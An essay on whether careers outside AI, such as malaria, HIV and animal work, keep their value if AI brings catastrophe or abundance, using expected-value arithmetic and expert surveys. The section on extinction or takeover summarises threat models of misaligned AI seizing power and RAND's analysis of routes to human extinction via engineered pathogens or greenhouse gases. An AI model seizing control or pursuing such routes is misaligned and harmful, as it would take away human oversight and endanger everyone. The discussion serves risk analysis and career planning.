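# Which possible AI futures leave room for non-AI careers to matter

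## The argument that AI leaves little for other careers to achieve

Many people choose a career partly for the good it can do, and work on problems such as malaria, the treatment of farmed animals, chronic disease or climate change. According to an increasingly common argument, such careers will change little that lasts, because artificial intelligence (AI) will soon either ruin the world or fix most of what is wrong with it. On this view, a non-AI career, meaning one aimed at a problem other than how AI develops, would matter mainly in futures where AI does neither.

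In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (February 2025), ScienceMon, a biologist in their thirties who works on cures for chronic lung diseases, applied the argument to their own life. They reasoned that if superintelligence came soon and went horribly, there would be no chance to help anyone in 2040, and that if it went wonderfully, nobody would need the help very badly. ScienceMon did not conclude that lung research was a mistake. They lacked the technical skills and the policy conviction to work on AI safety, but had pledged to give to charity, so they decided to give aggressively to global health while there was still time. The reasoning is a bigger problem for careers than for donations, because a donor can act on it this month, whereas a researcher trains for years and a new treatment takes years more to reach patients.

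Most of this debate has taken place within effective altruism, which *Effective altruism in depth* describes as both a research field that looks for the best ways to do good and a practical movement that acts on the findings. People in the movement already compare causes, so a claim that one cause makes the rest pointless directly affects career choices and funding.

### The terms of the debate

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation drastically, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress or replacing most human labour. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used the term for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more concrete tests is whether AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the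 world's full-time jobs in 2016.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The exact threshold for AGI varies, and Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* lists four prominent definitions. One, from Google DeepMind researchers, compares AI with the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Another, from OpenAI, requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

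AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is a system that speeds up science enormously by reading the literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, but remains limited elsewhere. This difference can matter a great deal to someone choosing a career. Such a system might make it cheap to grow meat from cells and still leave campaigning for animals to people. AGI would also campaign, and do it better than people, as Dickens (2026) points out in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, responding to animal advocates who treat AGI as a tool for speeding up research.

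AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers or humanity intend, and misaligned if it does not. (The intentions themselves may be good or bad.) An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that he co-founded, Todd sketched three possibilities that a timeline has to cover:

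- AI takes over AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030.
- Bottlenecks push the automated researcher into the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out, and a plateau follows that could last several decades.

The fast cases depend on a feedback loop. Todd estimates that once AI can do AI research, each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers on existing chips, and those researchers would design better AI. On the fastest schedule, AGI might arrive before today's first-year university students graduate, while on the slowest they could be well into middle age.

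### The steps of the argument

Laid out in order, the argument runs:

1. Transformative AI is coming, and soon enough to fall within the careers that people are now choosing.
2. It will end in catastrophe, with humanity dead or powerless, or in abundance, with AI solving most present problems.
3. Non-AI work changes little in either case. Catastrophe wipes out its benefits, and in abundance AI would have delivered them anyway.
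4. So the value of non-AI work is concentrated in the remaining futures, where transformative AI does not arrive, arrives late or leaves old problems in place.

The first two steps have to be claims about what is probable. If they were certain, no futures would remain for step 4 to refer to.

*EA and AI safety schism*, a forum essay by someone who had moved into operations work for AI safety, says that advanced AI "either kills us all or solves all problems". The writer, then in their twenties, wondered whether to bother saving for retirement. *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (Albert, 2025) defends the second half of this dilemma. It argues that anyone who expects superintelligence should also expect it to deal with global health, pandemics and animal welfare, provided that it is aligned, and Albert wants more time and money to go into making sure it is. *Do short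 AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (Clatterbuck and a co-author, July 2025), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, states the dilemma most clearly, but does so in order to rebut it.

Clatterbuck and her co-author separate three versions of the claim that AI makes other work pointless. The first is that aligned AI will solve the problems that other careers address. The second is that misaligned AI will be so disastrous that none of those problems will matter. The third is that AI will disrupt the world so thoroughly that present plans will be obsolete, so people should save their resources and wait until things are more stable.

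The version about obsolete plans does not fit neatly into the dilemma because it needs neither catastrophe nor abundance. It may also be the hardest of the three to answer in defense of a non-AI career. A study of how to build up clinics in a poor country could lose its use because AI had changed the country's economy and government. If so, some of the value that step 4 places in the remaining futures is missing from those too.

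In a reply to Dickens, James Özden reaches step 4 by a different route, without assuming that AI will have solved the problem. Dickens thinks the only plausible futures are ones where AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the world radically strange. Özden answered that if the world does become that strange, today's advocates have no predictable way to improve it for animals, so most of the difference they can make is in less strange worlds with long timelines. Their work might still affect the strange future, but nobody can tell beforehand whether the effects would be good or bad, so their expected value is about zero. Dickens agreed that planning for worlds without early AGI has value, and said the post had not been an attack on traditional advocacy.

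The argument depends most on step 2, because that step leaves so little room between the extremes. One reply to ScienceMon described a future between them, in which AI displaces almost all human labour, wealth depends mostly on what people owned beforehand, and billions are out of work and need assistance. Clatterbuck and her co-author recall that Bertrand Russell made a similar forecast about nuclear weapons in 1951. He expected that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end in human extinction, a collapse into barbarism or a single world government, but it ended in none of them. They grant that today's forecasters may be right, and one failed forecast is weak evidence about a different technology, but it does show how easily people can mistake a list of extreme outcomes for a complete one.

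### The value of a career as a sum

A little arithmetic makes it easier to see where people disagree. The expected value of an action is its value in each possible future, multiplied by that future's probability and added up. For a career this gives

expected value = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

where each p is the probability of one future and the matching d is the difference the work makes there, that is, how much better that future is with the work than without it. Another name for d is leverage. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note from the group Forethought, keeps the same two quantities apart when it compares early and late arrival dates for AGI.

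In an example with invented numbers, a medical researcher's career would be worth 100 units in a world that AI hardly changed. She gives catastrophe a probability of 20 per cent, abundance 50 per cent and all other futures 30 per cent. She thinks her work would be worth 0 units in catastrophe, 2 in abundance and 100 in the other futures. The expected value of her career is then 0 + 1 + 30, or 31 units, so it has lost more than two thirds of its value. Nearly all of what remains comes from the other futures, as expected from step 4.

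A colleague agrees with her about how much difference the work would make in each future, but puts catastrophe at 10 per cent, abundance at 20 and the rest at 70. His total is a little over 70 units. The value is just as concentrated in the remaining futures, but most of it survives. Suppose instead that she keeps her own probabilities but concludes that even a benevolent superintelligence would take years to get treatments into clinics, so her work is worth 40 units in abundance. Her total rises to 50, and two fifths of it now comes from abundance, which was dismissed in the original argument.

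So the argument makes two claims, and they need different evidence. One is that the differences are close to zero in catastrophe and in abundance. That is partly a question about malaria, meat or drug approval, on which people in those fields may know more than AI forecasters do. The other is that catastrophe and abundance together take up most of the probability, which is a question about AI. Someone who accepts only the claim about differences should plan for the remaining futures but has no reason yet to think the career a poor one. It takes both claims to make the total small. (Whether it is reasonable to plan for the favourable futures alone is a further question, since the others do not go away.)

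One reader of Clatterbuck and her co-author's article proposed a milder claim, that transformative AI reduces the expected value of other causes by perhaps 50 to 90 per cent rather than eliminating it. The reply was that no single discount could cover every project, because AI also makes some of them more valuable. For instance, restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does only moderate good while few people know how to make such weapons. If AI spreads that knowledge, the restrictions matter much more.

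### Undercut or outweighed

A career can also look bad because other work outweighs it, meaning that the career keeps its value but the alternative is worth more. This differs from AI undercutting a career, which means removing the value of its work. For example, someone who works for a bed net programme might do more good by moving to AI safety, even if the programme prevents as many deaths as its staff had hoped.

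Clatterbuck and her co-author address only how much AI undercuts other causes. A reader objected that this missed the main case for AI work, which is that AI is so important that it almost always outweighs other causes. If that is right, it hardly matters how much AI undercuts them. This seems correct as a point about choosing between careers, because the choice depends on comparing how much each would achieve.

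But the value of an AI career also depends on the difference this particular person could make in it. One commenter on Albert's post expected that any additional money or time they put into AGI would have no effect, whereas they could use either productively in global health. ScienceMon, who has no technical skills for AI safety, might say much the same. AI could remove most of the value of a lung-disease researcher's work, and that work could still be the most useful thing the researcher can do. A new graduate who has not yet specialised would give up far less by switching to AI than the researcher would.

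### Five futures

Five futures, taken one at a time, put the argument's premises to the test:

- AI causes human extinction or takes control.
- Well-aligned AI solves the problems that other careers work on.
- AI transforms the world, but old problems persist.
- AI stalls, people hold it back, or it changes society slowly.
- Transformation comes only after the work has paid off.

The two halves of the dilemma are extinction or takeover and a well-aligned solution. Step 4 places the value of non-AI work in the other three futures. The boundaries between these futures are not sharp. If AI designs a malaria vaccine that takes fifteen years to reach rural clinics, that could count as abundance because the vaccine exists, or as an old problem persisting because villagers are still waiting for it. A slow spread of AI through hospitals and farms might look like a stall for decades.

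The last future concerns timing, so it can overlap with any of the others in which transformation eventually comes. The important factor here is payoff time, the delay between doing work and its benefits arriving. When 80,000 Hours explained its shift towards AI, it suggested that people working on any cause consider whether to shorten their payoff times. A nurse who treats a child for malaria in 2027 has given that child at least the years up to 2035, whatever happens with AI then, whereas a student who begins medical training in 2027 may have treated very few patients by 2035.

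## If AI causes human extinction or takes control

In this future, developers build misaligned AI that is far more capable than people, and it takes control. It might kill everyone, or leave people alive with no say over what happens to them. Doctors, animal campaigners and climate scientists would lose most of what they had hoped to achieve after the takeover.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a very speculative estimate that a takeover would kill about half of all living people in expectation and have a 25 per cent chance of causing extinction. He defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power without getting it through trade with humans. The AIs might kill large numbers of people to make the takeover easier, or they might later expand industry so fast that they boil the oceans, killing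 people as a by-product. Keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, so AIs that cared about humans even slightly might do it. Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on AIs caring a little, which he thinks is about 85 per cent likely. One reader put the likelihood at 10 to 15 per cent at most.

Even if people survived an AI takeover, much of what they had worked for might be lost. AIs that cared only slightly about humans could keep them in a shelter while destroying the rest of the biosphere. Protected forests and networks of rural clinics would be destroyed too.

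Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, studied with two colleagues whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed, and concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Firing all of the world's nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors too. The team found two other routes more plausible. An AI could release a combination of engineered pathogens, if it could also reach the communities that isolated themselves, or it could produce a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide.

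The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that an AI in control would not need to hurry, because people would probably never regain control. This seems right if the AI's control is permanent. In that case, the important date for someone planning a career is when people lose control, even if extinction comes centuries later or never.

### How much of a career's value is lost

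A catastrophe cannot undo benefits that have already arrived, such as the extra years of a child whom a nurse has treated for malaria. Only the later benefits are at risk. If B is the benefit delivered before the catastrophe would happen, L is the benefit that would follow if it never happened, and p is its probability, then

expected value = B + (1 − p)L

This assumes that catastrophe destroys all later benefits, and it ignores everything else that AI might change. Suppose that a vaccination programme would prevent 1,000 deaths before the possible catastrophe and 9,000 after it:

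| Probability of catastrophe | Later benefits that remain | Deaths prevented, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 9,100 |
| 50% | 50% | 5,500 |
| 95% | 5% | 1,450 |

So the risk of catastrophe makes a career nearly worthless only if the probability is very high and most of the career's benefits come late. Clatterbuck and her co-author similarly argue that if the risk is 10 per cent, work on animal welfare and global health will still have been important in the other 90 per cent of cases.

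The risk also cuts all benefits due in a given year by the same proportion, whether they come from malaria work or climate work. It is therefore a reason to prefer one of these careers to the other only if that career's benefits come sooner.

### Estimates of the probability

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of p from eleven prominent people, ranging from less than 0.01 per cent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). A career keeps a thousandth of its later value on Yampolskiy's estimate and practically all of it on LeCun's. Only three of the eleven give estimates above 50 per cent.

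These people are not all estimating the same thing. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 per cent, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him describing the outcome as something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". People might survive and recover from that.

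In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. One version asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer to this version was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers running from 0 to 70 per cent. A 5 per cent risk would reduce the expected later benefits of a non-AI career by only 5 per cent, though AI has advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey.

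Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied far less. Those answers probably reflect the models' training data, which may include the published surveys, so a chatbot's estimate is unlikely to be an independent opinion.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, treats disasters of different sizes separately. It covers the ninth round of questions to a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a major harm event, defined as one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Experts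 and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. They most often expected it to start with cyberattacks or with errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

The institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. It described two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's probabilities were:

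| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 62 per cent and 10 per cent figures are compatible because the first uses a threshold of 50 deaths and the second a threshold of more than 800 million. Neither is the probability that all later work loses its value. Many catastrophes above the higher threshold would leave most people alive, and a takeover that killed few people would fall below it but could still ruin everyone's plans. Even if the rapid figures did describe a total loss, a treatment that reached patients in the 2040s would lose at most 5 per cent of its value in that decade, because half of the risk up to 2100 falls after 2050.

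An earlier study by the institute, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Even on the concerned group's estimate, later benefits would keep four fifths of their expected value.

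### The comparison with nuclear war

People have lived with the threat of worldwide nuclear war for decades. Clatterbuck and her co-author point out that such a war would also make very little of today's work matter, yet few people think everyone should stop what they are doing to work on preventing one. Surgeons kept training throughout the Cold War, and most of their patients benefited.

They also give reasons why AI may deserve more attention than nuclear weapons:

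- The probability may be much higher. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who in his book *The Precipice* put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. (He has since changed these numbers slightly.)
- The loss may be more complete. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, as Vermeer's team also found, whereas misaligned AI might kill everyone or keep people alive in a terrible state for good.
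- People are still developing the technology, so working on AI now may be like working on nuclear weapons in 1943.

They regard the gap in probability as a difference of degree. On Ord's figures, AI reduces the expected value of later work by a hundred times as much as nuclear weapons do, but about 90 per cent remains. The comparison with 1943 suggests that a person could achieve more by working on AI, which supports the claim that AI work outweighs other careers. It doesn't make a malaria programme any less useful.

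One weakness of the comparison is that it relies on what people actually did about nuclear weapons, when perhaps far more of them should have worked on preventing a war. It works better as a check on consistency. Anyone who thinks a 10 per cent risk makes ordinary careers pointless has to explain why a 1 per cent risk would not already remove a noticeable part of the value of those careers.

### Disasters that people survive

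Many of the disasters that experts call catastrophic would leave nearly everyone alive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. It defined a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths, which is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. These chances cannot be added together, since one disaster might involve several of the risks.

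After a disaster like that, some non-AI careers would matter more than they do now. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a country's power grid for weeks, hospitals would need staff who could treat patients without computers, and cities would need people who could keep supplying food and clean water. A crop scientist who had developed varieties that grow without imported fertiliser might save more lives in the year after a disaster than in the rest of their career. But other useful work, such as a health programme that relies on foreign donors and imported drugs, might stop altogether.

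Some of the same work could make extinction less likely. Vermeer recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance, because these steps reduce the danger whether or not AI is the cause. Clatterbuck and her co-author add that pandemic preparedness builds expertise and habits of international cooperation that governments could use in an AI crisis. Experts also attribute much of global catastrophic risk to sources other than AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30 per cent in the slow scenario.

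### Lasting oppression or suffering

People could also survive but live in a future that stays bad. A government might use AI to watch and control its citizens so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it from power, or AI might make factory farming so cheap that it grew to include many times as many animals as today. Either could become a lock-in, an arrangement so hard to reverse that it shapes the long-run future.

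Clatterbuck and her co-author argue that work that helps avoid such futures becomes more important as AI advances. A lawyer who strengthens the courts' independence in the 2020s might make it harder for a president to seize power with AI in the 2030s. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least four of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040, compared with two today (China and Russia).

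Moral and political work would probably matter most if people still control the AI, because the AI would then carry out whatever those people had come to value. A misaligned AI that has taken over may not act on voters' views about how chickens should be treated. Earlier campaigning could still have some effect if it changed what the AI learned in training, but this route seems much less reliable, because an AI that departs from what its developers intended may also depart from what the campaigners hoped for.

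### Reducing the risk for the sake of the same patients

A doctor might accept all of this and still have a strong reason to leave medicine. If the risk is high and people can lower it, lowering it protects her own patients and everyone else's. It also protects animals, if they would otherwise be destroyed or farmed in far greater numbers.

Suppose her programme would save 10,000 lives in a country of 50 million people. Cutting the probability of human extinction by 1 in 5,000 would save as many lives in expectation in that country alone, but one person is very unlikely to achieve that. A cut of 1 in 10 million would save, in expectation, five people there and about 800 worldwide, not counting future generations. If she cares equally about patients everywhere, 800 is the number to compare with what she could achieve in medicine.

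Some evidence suggests that the danger depends partly on what people do in the next few years. The experts questioned by Saeri and colleagues thought that practical, cost-effective measures would cut the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI by 8 percentage points, to 9 per cent by 2030. That estimate covers the combined efforts of companies and governments, and harms on the scale of a million deaths rather than extinction, so it doesn't show how much the doctor would add by switching to AI work. But if she could contribute even a tiny part of the reduction, that might be the most useful thing she could do for her patients.

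## If well-aligned AI solves the problems other careers work on

In this future, developers build a superintelligence that does what people intend, and people direct it at disease and poverty. A girl born in a Malawian village in 2035 might grow up without malaria, in a family that always has enough to eat. The charities that worked on those problems would close because the problems had been solved.

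In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that if the arrival of superintelligence goes well, it will bring cures for all diseases and treatments that return old people to youthful health. About 170,000 people die every day. If AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 17,000 people a day, more than the 10,000 that the doctor who was thinking of leaving medicine would save through her whole programme.

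The argument that AI could solve poverty rests on economic growth. In 2023 the United States gave more than $55 billion in development aid, or 0.24 per cent of its national income. If AI made the American economy ten times as large and the share stayed the same, aid would rise to more than $550 billion a year. Each dollar would also help more if AI made food and medicine cheaper. So in its strongest form, the argument doesn't require people to care more about the poor, provided that AI makes helping them cheap enough.

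A reader of the forum essay *The costs of caution* doubted that the poor would see much of this wealth, and asked why AI would not be used to give the rich slightly longer lives and the middle classes bigger houses. There is some support for this doubt, because a country can give away a smaller share of its income even as it gets richer. In March 2025, when the US was richer than ever, its government announced that it would cancel 83 per cent of the programmes run by its main aid agency, USAID.

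Clatterbuck and her co-author at Rethink Priorities want people who say that AI will solve a problem to explain how, especially if human intelligence has failed to solve it. They also object that the same reasoning implies AI will solve the problems AI researchers work on. This objection seems only partly right. A superintelligence could take over a lot of work on AI policy, but somebody has to align it before anyone can rely on its help.

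### Testing whether AI can solve a problem

Clatterbuck and her co-author suggest judging projects one at a time, and they offer a tentative test with four parts:

- **Kinds of progress:** Does success need scientific, economic, cultural or political progress, or several of these?
- **AI's abilities:** How good is AI likely to be at each kind that the project needs?
- **Opponents:** Will AI also help people who want the project to fail?
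- **Timing:** How soon will the project's benefits arrive?

The number of kinds of progress a project needs matters because the project can fail for lack of any one of them. If AI had an 80 per cent chance of providing each kind, it would solve a purely scientific problem 80 per cent of the time. It would solve a problem that needed all four kinds about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This assumes that the four chances are independent, which they might not be with superintelligence. An AI that could design a vaccine might also find a cheap way to make it and write an argument that persuades a health minister, so the chances would rise together.

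Clatterbuck and her co-author are most confident about AI's scientific abilities, particularly on problems with a huge number of options to search and a clear measure of success. They also expect AI to help with economic obstacles by making things more efficient, but they are much less sure about culture and politics. They admit that a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to change both. However, an AI that does what people intend might refuse to manipulate them into wanting something else, and alignment would then limit how fast it could change a country's politics.

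Otherwise similar problems can differ in whether they involve opponents who can also use AI. For example, AI can help citizens deliberate, but it can also help a dictator watch them, so human work may determine which use prevails. A project that produces results within a year or two leaves AI little chance to make it unnecessary. But Clatterbuck and her co-author warn against assuming that every slow project is a poor choice, since some slow work, such as building a social movement, could affect how people use AI when it arrives.

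### Malaria drugs and HIV treatment

AI seems likely to solve problems like the search for a new malaria drug. There are an enormous number of possible molecules, and researchers can measure whether a molecule kills the parasite. No industry profits from malaria, so none has a reason to use AI to protect it. The parasite can evolve resistance to a new drug, but AI could help design the next one.

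Eliminating malaria takes political agreement and delivery as well as new technology. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds bed nets, lists technologies that could change the charity's work: vaccines, new insecticides and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through wild mosquitoes. AI could speed up research on all of these, but governments would still have to agree to the release of altered mosquitoes that can cross borders, and people would still have to deliver nets and vaccines to villages. When the United States suspended its malaria contracts in 2025, one estimate was that a year of disrupted supplies would cause nearly 15 million extra cases and 107,000 extra deaths. A chemist developing malaria drugs therefore has more reason than a supply chain manager to worry that AI will make their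 work unnecessary.

HIV is a clearer example of how little a scientific solution can achieve by itself. In *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), the executive director of UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, recalls when a diagnosis was effectively a death sentence. Now 32.1 million people receive treatment, 29 million of them in developing countries. A twice-yearly injection, lenacapavir, can also prevent infection, but by October 2026 only 175,000 people in nine sub-Saharan African countries had received it.

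Price explains part of the delay. UNAIDS expects generic versions from 2027, at $40 per person per year in eligible lower-income countries. Other obstacles would remain even if the drug were free. Some gay men avoid clinics because they fear arrest, and some sex workers avoid them because staff humiliate them. International HIV assistance fell by 18 per cent in 2025, and the community organisations that reach these groups were among the first to lose their funding. By this test, work on HIV needs a lot of political and cultural progress, and organised opponents of that progress could use AI in their own campaigns.

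Clatterbuck and her co-author use HIV in the same way, and add that political failure will cause an estimated 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. The number is accurate, but it is an estimate of deaths from cuts to USAID funding, not of deaths from HIV. It comes from a study of 133 countries, in which researchers estimated how death rates from 2001 to 2021 varied with the agency's spending per person, after adjusting for factors such as national income and sanitation. They then compared a forecast in which funding stayed at its 2023 level with one in which it fell by 83 per cent in 2025 and ended from 2026. The second forecast had 14.05 million more deaths by 2030, with an uncertainty interval of 8.5 to 19.7 million, including 4.5 million deaths of children under five.

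Those deaths are from all causes, and USAID paid for food, clean water and schools as well as medicine. The researchers cite a separate model in which cuts to international aid cause 770,000 to 2.93 million deaths from HIV alone over the same years. They caution that their own results strongly support, but do not prove, a causal link between funding and deaths.

A newer analysis of aid from all donors projects 22.6 million extra deaths by 2030 if the cuts are severe and 9.4 million if aid continues its earlier decline, as Collins (2026) reports in *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths*. These forecasts depend heavily on what governments do next. Clatterbuck and her co-author went too far when they wrote that political changes had eliminated the support for delivering HIV treatment, since tens of millions of people still receive it. But even in the lower projections, a great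 many people could die of conditions that medicine can already prevent or treat.

Someone who expects abundance could answer that better science would make delivery easier. Two injections a year are much easier for a patient and a clinic to manage than a daily pill, and a single injection that cured HIV would be easier still. This weakens the idea that scientific and political obstacles are independent, but it doesn't remove the political obstacles, because the patient still has to be able to visit a clinic safely at least once.

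### What limits science when AI does the reasoning

The hope that AI will cure diseases quickly assumes that more intelligence means faster cures. Scientists' experience with current AI provides some evidence on this. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of this time back into research, but about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

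The extra ideas seem to be coming faster than laboratories can test them. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. Codreanu told Hall that how long checking takes varies a lot by field. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist checking an AI prediction about a protein has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

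A simple formula shows why this matters. If a fraction f of a project's time goes on reasoning, and AI makes the reasoning s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Take a drug that needs ten years of work, four of them spent on reasoning and six on experiments and trials. Even if AI did all the reasoning instantly, the drug would still take six years, which is only about 1.7 times as fast. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, make the same point in words: faster work on some tasks may do little for scientific progress if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. They studied 1,819 academics who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Nonetheless, 98 per cent of those who answered their survey expected AI to speed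 up discovery in their field. People who sign up for such a plan are probably more optimistic than their colleagues.

A growing backlog doesn't mean that discovery has slowed down. A laboratory that used to have ten ideas a year and test all ten might now have thirty and test fifteen. Its backlog would grow by fifteen ideas a year, but it would get 50 per cent more results. The survey also relied on what scientists said about themselves, and its online panels may have included too many frequent users of AI. Most of its authors work for Google, which sells AI, although that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the bottlenecks.

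The bigger problem is that Codreanu and colleagues measured how human scientists use the AI of 2026, so their results cannot establish what a superintelligence would do. A superintelligence might shorten the experiments as well as the reasoning. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes how scientific AI has to choose which ideas to pursue before any reach a laboratory, by weighing how plausible each one is, what it costs and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. If choosing better meant testing five compounds instead of a hundred, most of the backlog would not matter.

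AI might also design and run its own laboratories. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that work with animals is much harder to automate, and that existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Better robots could remove these limits. Codreanu left the same possibility open when he told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that discovery is still constrained by tasks that AI "may not yet be very good at".

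Some delays look harder to remove. To find out whether a drug is safe to take for five years, doctors may have to follow patients for five years, unless AI can predict the result reliably enough that regulators accept the prediction instead. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach people around the world.

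This suggests that some careers would matter in a future of abundance because they would bring AI's benefits to people sooner. About 170,000 people die each day, so each month's delay in delivering a cure for everything would mean about five million deaths. A regulator who finds a safe way to approve drugs a few months sooner, or a health official who builds a network of clinics that can deliver any new vaccine, might save far more people with AI's discoveries than with today's medicines. They would have to do much of this work before the discoveries arrive, and it would matter less if AI could soon build a better delivery system.

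### People who live long enough to benefit

Saving someone's life now could also be worth more than usual if abundance is coming, because that person might live to enjoy it. Something similar happened on a small scale when combination treatment for HIV became standard in rich countries in 1996. Patients whose doctors had kept them alive until then could gain decades of life.

The gain from superintelligence could be much bigger. Bostrom estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live roughly 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). He uses these figures to work out when humanity should launch superintelligence, not to choose between charities or careers.

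Nardo, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to charities. A donor could spend $5,000 to save a five-year-old in Zambia from malaria or to give five Kenyan families $1,000 each. Nardo argues that anyone who would otherwise think these equally good should prefer to save the child if they expect superintelligence, because it would make lives much longer and much better. By extension, the prospect of abundance would strengthen the case for a career in vaccination more than the case for a career raising farmers' incomes.

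How much more depends on how we value the extra centuries. The table assumes that the child would ordinarily live for another 65 years, and has some chance of surviving to receive treatments that raise this to 1,400. It gives the value of saving her as a multiple of its ordinary value, calculated in three ways. The first counts every year equally. The second counts extra years for less in a life that is already long, using a rate that Bostrom takes from health economics. The third reduces the value of each year by 3 per cent for every year it lies in the future, which is his medium discount rate.

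| Chance that she receives the treatments | Every year counts equally | Extra years count for less in a long life | Later years discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 11.3 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

So a 10 per cent chance of the treatments could triple the value of saving the child, or make almost no difference. The 3 per cent discount matters so much because it makes 65 years count as about 29 and 1,400 years as only about 33. Many philosophers reject this kind of discount, since it treats a person's happiness as less important just because it comes later. The table also leaves out improvements in quality of life. If life became twice as good 20 years from now, the long life would be worth about 1.8 ordinary ones even with the discount.

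The chance in the left-hand column may be small, because the child has to survive until the treatments exist, AI must not cause a catastrophe first, and the treatments have to reach Zambia. Bostrom notes that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more than others, but he leaves the question aside. Most people who now receive HIV treatment live in developing countries, but activists had to fight drug companies' monopolies to make that happen, and many patients died in the meantime.

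Bostrom also considers only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who cares equally about people not yet born might give the child's extra centuries less weight. If a society with abundant resources chose its population size, one more survivor might mean one fewer new person, and the total number of happy years might hardly change.

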